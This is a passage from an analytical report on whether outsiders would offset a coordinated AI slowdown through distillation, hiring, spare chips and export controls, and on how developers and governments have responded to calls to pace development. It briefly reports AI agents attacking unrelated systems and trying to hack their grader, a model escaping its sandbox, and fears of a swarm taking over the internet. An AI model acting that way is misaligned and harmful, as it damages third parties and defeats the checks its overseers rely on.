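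Those estimates cover progress from all sources, including the outsiders' own laboratories, so they don't show how much outsiders would lose if members stopped publishing. The range is also too wide to use for planning. Barnett concludes that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research as well as on large training runs.

Open models are harder to take back. A leading one takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Any model that members released before an agreement would stay available to outsiders, and a pause would only prevent newer releases. Models can also pass from outsiders to members, since Moonshot, a Chinese developer, releases its Kimi models openly. Gan's model leaves out this reverse flow, so a paused leader learns nothing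 from a follower that has overtaken it.

### Training on a rival's outputs

*Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also train on those models' answers. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September 2026 it accused seven Chinese companies of more than 150 million such exchanges, according to Winzheng's *Anthropic Publishes 154-Page Threat Report* (2026).

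Anthropic competes with these companies, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much anyone's model improved. Developers' progress after the supply of data shrank is better evidence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new defenses had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99% by October. The Chinese developer Z.ai then missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards were part of the reason.

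Moonshot's work also slowed. It began distilling models from Google and Meta once those from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to copy, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). These accounts rest on unnamed sources but are consistent with each other. They suggest that an agreement covering most of the leading developers would reduce distillation by less than those developers' share of the field, because a single leading developer outside it could supply everyone else.

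The US companies blocked copying while they continued to advance, whereas members of an agreement would stop advancing and presumably keep selling their existing models. Outsiders could then keep distilling those models until they matched them. A pause alone gradually reduces what outsiders gain from distillation, as in the table, while a pause combined with strong defenses would eliminate most of that gain immediately. In Gan's full version, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to 14.9, because the follower closes the rest of the gap through its own research.

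Anthropic also warns that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. If that is right, progress outside an agreement could be more dangerous than the same progress inside it, just as a factory that moves to a country with dirtier power pollutes more for the same output.

### Researchers who move

When members slow down, outsiders have fewer new ideas and models to copy, but more people to hire. People who work on making models more capable have less to do at a company that has stopped that work. If they join an outsider, it gains their knowledge and their future work. In the example, this would add to the follower's own research, the part of its progress that doesn't shrink as it catches up.

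Barnett points out that if an agreement restricts research and checks compliance by interviewing researchers, they could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. But few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret program without anyone noticing. An open program wouldn't need to hide its recruiting, and because so few people can do this work, a handful of departures could matter.

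This is a warning about what might happen and does not report how many people have moved. Members could reduce the risk by giving their researchers other work, such as the safety research that continues under Gan's pauses. Barnett notes that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems came to do most AI research.

### Whether unused chips would go to outsiders

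Cheaper chips could cause leakage in the same way as cheaper oil. A developer that stops training larger models needs fewer chips, and outsiders might buy or rent the ones it no longer wants.

In November 2026, the mechanism ran in the opposite direction. New US rules restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers, and data centers in Asia began offering the spare capacity to American buyers. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity.

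So computing power that one side gives up can reach the other within weeks. The rule may not explain the whole 7% drop in rental prices, though, because they had already fallen during October, before it came out. At $7.19, the price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, so a small drop in demand doesn't make chips cheap.

Restraint by members might free fewer chips than one would expect. If members stopped capability research and used the chips for safety work or to serve customers instead, none would come onto the market. By comparison, members have fewer other uses for oil they no longer need for driving.

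To illustrate how much the leftover chips might matter, suppose members have 80 units of computing power and outsiders have 20. Members stop using 40 units for research, keep 30 of those for other purposes and rent 10 to outsiders. Outsiders' computing power rises by half, and under Gan's assumption about research, their research speeds up by 22%. In the constant-speed example, the follower then catches up in about 11 months instead of 12.

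The effect would be larger if members also cancelled orders for new chips, since each generation is much more powerful than the last. But few factories make advanced chips, and Barnett regards their output as fairly easy to track. Governments inside an agreement could therefore decide who gets the chips that members no longer want, which they can hardly do with oil. Chips already sold are harder to control. Barnett adds that governments expecting a restriction might stockpile chips, in which case some of the leakage would occur before the agreement began.

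### Limits on what outsiders can buy

The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, for reasons unrelated to any slowdown of its own. Chinese developers could still rent these chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) describes this as a way around the limits on shipments, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets it.

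Under the rule, sellers need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to linked data centers as a group, so operators can't avoid it by splitting the work across sites. Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a license too, unless the buyer is American.

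Much of the rule's effect is still to come, because data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Before the rule, Chinese companies had remote access in 2026 to foreign computing power equal to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and a forecast put the figure at 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian-language report.

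Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. Unnamed people familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. This is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot is more exposed than some rivals because it trains its models on rented chips abroad.

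The company was already seeking Nvidia chips in Europe before the rule appeared (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It has since stepped up that search and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused it of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). If the accusation is true, earlier limits on shipments did not stop the company from using the chips.

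Chinese data centers can't yet make up the difference. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images of cooling equipment and data on chip sales to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It estimates about 81,000 H100 equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Only a couple of the other Chinese sites reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which on current plans will remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

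Chip production figures support the same conclusion about the two countries' totals, for which one pair of sites is only weak evidence. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number. Each Huawei chip delivers about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so the combined performance of Huawei's chips is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. If each chip is equivalent to half an H100, as Huawei's newest one is, the year's production equals about 750,000 H100s, which is less than the capacity Chinese companies were renting abroad.

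Export rules would also limit how outsiders could respond to an agreement, if the members' governments kept the rules in place. But they cover only some outsiders, and an American developer that refused to join could buy the chips the members gave up. Money is another constraint. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

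Slower hardware also delays a follower less than one might expect. In Gan's full version, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. At first the follower learns most of what it needs from the leader, and limits on chips do not prevent that.

### Whether limits push outsiders to build their own

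An outsider that can't buy members' chips has more reason to make its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that blocking smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time has put Huawei at the center of China's AI industry. Z.ai has switched on part of a data center that runs on Chinese chips. It has also released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. The chip shortage may therefore also be encouraging more efficient methods.

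In Gan's terms, the limits would reduce the follower's research now and make it grow faster later. They would also reduce the members' influence, because a government can refuse a license for chips in Malaysia but has no similar control over a data center that uses Huawei chips.

The strength of this argument depends on what limits Huawei's production. Somala and Bye point to manufacturing, since export controls keep China from buying the machines that make the densest chips, and Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. New orders from Moonshot and others would let Huawei expand quickly if it lacked customers, but they can't do much about a manufacturing limit in the short run. Huawei also published its plans for better chips in 2025, well before the rule on remote access, so it would probably have built many of them without the rule.

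Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both performance and total production. This assumes Nvidia keeps improving. If members froze their own supply at its 2026 level, Huawei would reach that level in about 2030. The risk that a pause of a year or two would push outsiders towards making their own chips is therefore small compared with the computing power the limits withhold. If a pause lasted into the 2030s, members would have to assume that China could supply itself and that refusing it a license would no longer slow it down much.

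## How developers and governments have responded to calls for slower AI development

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of two rival companies agreed the same day. The three months since give some evidence of how developers respond to one another outside theoretical models and laboratory experiments. The evidence is weak because the companies have promised much more than they have done, and an accident at OpenAI had already given all of them a reason to be careful.

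### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (*recursive self-improvement*). Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

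Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave, but that an extra year or two to study today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps:

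- *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading developer gives an outside team, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and it reports incidents.
- *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with support from their governments.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

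Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow development but could let others verify a slowdown later. The second step would limit the speed of development, and Anthropic did not offer to take it before others did.

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. He accepted that a shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also backed the call, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. President Trump did not back it and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of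 Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman and Musk*.

Altman and Musk endorsed a joint slowdown, but we can't infer from that how either would respond if Anthropic slowed down alone. As in Gan's model of competing labs, a developer may want everyone to slow down but still prefer to race if only its rival slows down.

Competition law is another obstacle. According to Constantin, Amodei wants a waiver from US antitrust law so that companies can coordinate. Without one, a company that wanted to match a rival's slowdown might have to do so without discussing it with the rival. Legal caution may therefore explain some of the companies' inaction since September, although antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down by itself.

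The proposal also suits a company that is already ahead, because the leader stays in front if every company slows by the same amount. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to list its shares when Amodei wrote the essay. Companies further back can agree with the principle and still have good reason to resist any particular limit.

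### An accord on safety but not on speed

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee oversees the other three layers. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

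The Accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of development, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety.

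That day, OpenAI signed the Accord but also launched products that let AI work more independently. Altman announced that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

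Six companies thus accepted the same safety duties without agreeing to slow down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that people often confuse setting safety standards with slowing development. A government could slow AI development to give society more time to adjust without setting any safety standard, and it could set strict standards without wanting development to slow. Leicht lists three ways to pace development: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety tests that a company must pass before it continues, and direct limits on how much progress it may make in a given time. The Accord's reported terms include none of these.

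Safety practices may spread more easily because they are less of a burden on a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how they spread through hiring. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it strongly affects the industry.

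That account comes from someone with an interest in it and includes no figures. It is plausible for a practice like outside evaluation, which a company can adopt without falling behind. It is less plausible for a slower pace of development. Some researchers would admire a company that held back, but others want to work on the most advanced models and might leave for a faster rival.

By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei credited the Accord with advocating similar steps across the industry. But the Accord's version is weaker, since an auditor can check a company's controls without having an employee's access. It is also less clear how much action has followed Altman's promise. Anthropic's rivals have accepted outside checks in principle, which is the closest they have come to matching any of the three steps.

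### Cuts in speed so far

OpenAI slowed down first, almost four weeks before Amodei's first essay, in response to its own accident rather than a rival's restraint. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

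In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January at the earliest, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, and it will wait longer if necessary. Amodei, its CEO, stressed that no incident had prompted the decision.

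Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety work and will now move more than 100 others, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

Two leading developers have slowed part of their work within about three months of each other, but one was not necessarily following the other. In his September essay, Amodei gave the incident at OpenAI as a main reason for slowing down, and urged every developer to act as if the same thing had happened to it. The accident might have changed Anthropic's view of the danger even if OpenAI had not paused. It is similarly hard to tell imitation from a shared cause in studies of carbon pricing when neighbouring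 countries adopt similar policies.

The cuts are also smaller than they sound. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimated their effects with an AI Futures Project model of AI progress. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
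| 14-day wait before a new model helps with AI research | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei suggests as a legal requirement | The same two milestones come about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

A delay of 42 days shrinks to two or three because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay slightly. The estimates for the waiting periods are probably too high. They assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and the estimate for the longer wait also assumes that it applies to every small improvement, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Lifland doesn't estimate the effect of the staff moves, which could matter more than the late start if they take many people out of capability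 research.

Some readers doubted that the delay changed Anthropic's plans. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. At best, an outsider can see when training starts, but not when the company would otherwise have started it. Measuring Russia's response to other countries' mackerel quotas raised the same problem. Evaluators with access to Anthropic's internal plans could settle the question in this case.

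Even if the delay is real, it is too small to reveal how rivals respond. If the delay is worth two and a half days of progress and another developer sped up enough to offset 20% of it, that developer would gain half a day. Nobody could distinguish that gain from normal variation in the pace of research, and a half-day slowdown would be just as hard to detect. The announcement was also less than a week old in early December, so rivals had had little time to respond.

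The quickest response came from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the day Anthropic announced the delay, they published an essay calling on AI companies to set common safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far its intelligence exceeds that of humans, 爱范儿 reported. Like Altman's statement in September, the essay proposed collective action.

Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to running models for customers. Leicht notes that limits of this kind are easy to measure and agree on but also fairly easy to game. Leicht adds that cynics might point out that Meta has generally been better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs, so it would give up less than its rivals. Whatever Meta's motive, the change would cut its research, and other developers could respond.

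### Written rules for responding to rivals

Developers have also set out how they might react to one another. Their safety frameworks describe the safeguards a model needs before the company releases it or develops it further, and some of these requirements depend on what other companies do. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the requirements can differ from one version to the next.

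OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own safety requirements if a rival develops or releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. The rationale is that the rival has already raised the danger and OpenAI's safeguards can do less to reduce it. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't add meaningfully to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

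Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific. The company warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some measures protect society only if they are widely adopted.

Both clauses make safeguards strategic complements, because a company may do less when its rivals do less. OpenAI's last condition limits this effect. If two developers each had to stay stricter than the other, neither could use the other to justify weakening its safeguards. A third developer without such a rule could still lead both to weaken theirs, but only to just above its own level.

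Anthropic's policy once had a clause much like OpenAI's. In the version it adopted in February 2026, the company committed to delaying development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This commitment covers speed as well as safeguards, but it could work badly when a rival is catching up. Because it applies only if Anthropic considers itself ahead, it would lapse once the rival drew level, which is when both firms slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Anthropic could still choose to slow down, but its rival would have less reason to count on it.

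### The case that outsiders would speed up

Those who expect outsiders to take advantage of a slowdown usually have China in mind. US officials have argued that a moratorium would give China the lead. Xu Zhijun of Huawei has argued that China should catch up first and judge the risk afterwards, which suggests that restraint by American companies would give China an opportunity. Anthropic shares some of this worry. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China's government to catch up. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

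The gaps between developers are short enough to make this a serious concern. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all progress stopped for six weeks, a leading American company would lose between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size over China, and about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Lifland's estimate of two to three days would be only 1 or 2% of a six-month lead.

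However, most of this argument shows only that outsiders would carry on and overtake developers that slow down. Leakage would require outsiders to speed up in response, which takes spare resources. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and those already using all they can get have little room to speed up when Anthropic slows down. American rivals have more room, since they could move computing power from serving customers to research or hire people who want to keep working on capabilities. The rivals most able to speed up may therefore be the ones whose leaders have publicly supported slowing down.

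Outsiders that continue at their existing pace could still defeat the purpose of a slowdown if they reached dangerous capabilities soon after the members would have, and with weaker safeguards. Leakage would be zero, but the slowdown would have delayed those capabilities only briefly.

### The case that they race because the leaders do

The opposite view is that developers race mainly because others do, so a leader that slows down gives the rest much less reason to hurry. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further, arguing that Anthropic's approach leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's safety standards are, in his view, inadequate.

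If rivals speed up when the leader does, they should also slow down when it does. Amodei could accept this for American companies and still reject a pause because of China. But this reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that a leader can improve rivals' safety practices by example but must wait for governments before it slows down much.

Xu's position also fits this view, though less obviously. A company trying to catch up sets its target by what the leader has achieved. If the leader stops, the company reaches that target sooner, and the time to judge the risk also comes sooner. It is unclear whether the company would then slow down, and by that point it would have more to lose by doing so.

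Developers have reasons to move quickly besides keeping up with the leaders. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors it could sell into a market worth $30 trillion. That prospect remains when a rival slows down, and may even improve. Amodei also wants AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty, which would be a reason to move quickly even for a company without rivals.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post gave illustrative odds for the choice Anthropic faces. In that example, AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if a less careful company does so instead. Anthropic therefore shouldn't stop if the other company would carry on. If the chance rises to 95% when both slow down (a figure added here for illustration), Anthropic should stop if it thinks the other company is at least 57% likely to follow. The threshold was only 17% in Fudenberg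 and Koh's example, where the leader lost very little by waiting.

People who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about whether to stop first, because they expect different responses. A developer's opinion of its rivals also matters a great deal, as the commenter's odds illustrate. If Anthropic thought the other company was just as careful, it would expect no loss of safety from stopping, even if the other company never followed.

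### What governments might do

A law covering every American developer would solve part of the problem, since only foreign developers would remain outside it. In November Amodei proposed five principles for such a law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a government power to block training that poses an unacceptable risk. Leicht expects American politicians to slow AI down at some point, with or without a deal with China, because fast progress and further incidents would alarm them and the US lead is large enough that fear of China is no longer a sufficient reason to do nothing. Leicht warns that they may simply shut down a lab or ban new models if nobody has prepared a better method by then.

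Amodei and Lifland want governments to deal with China in different ways. Amodei would seek coordination while keeping export controls, and according to Mowshowitz he supports three bills on chips. On this view, the United States can take reasonable precautions because it has a lead and other ways to hold China back. The two governments have made a small start on coordination. In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a safety measure that would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

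Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead would allow without a deal.

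A pause, like the early cuts in Brandt and Nannerup's climate model, would work as a signal only if a government that cared less would be unwilling to copy it. A delay that loses only two or three days of progress fails that test, since a developer that wanted only good publicity would readily accept it. Chinese officials could also see American restraint combined with export controls as a way to keep China behind, particularly when some of its proponents say openly that the United States must stay ahead.
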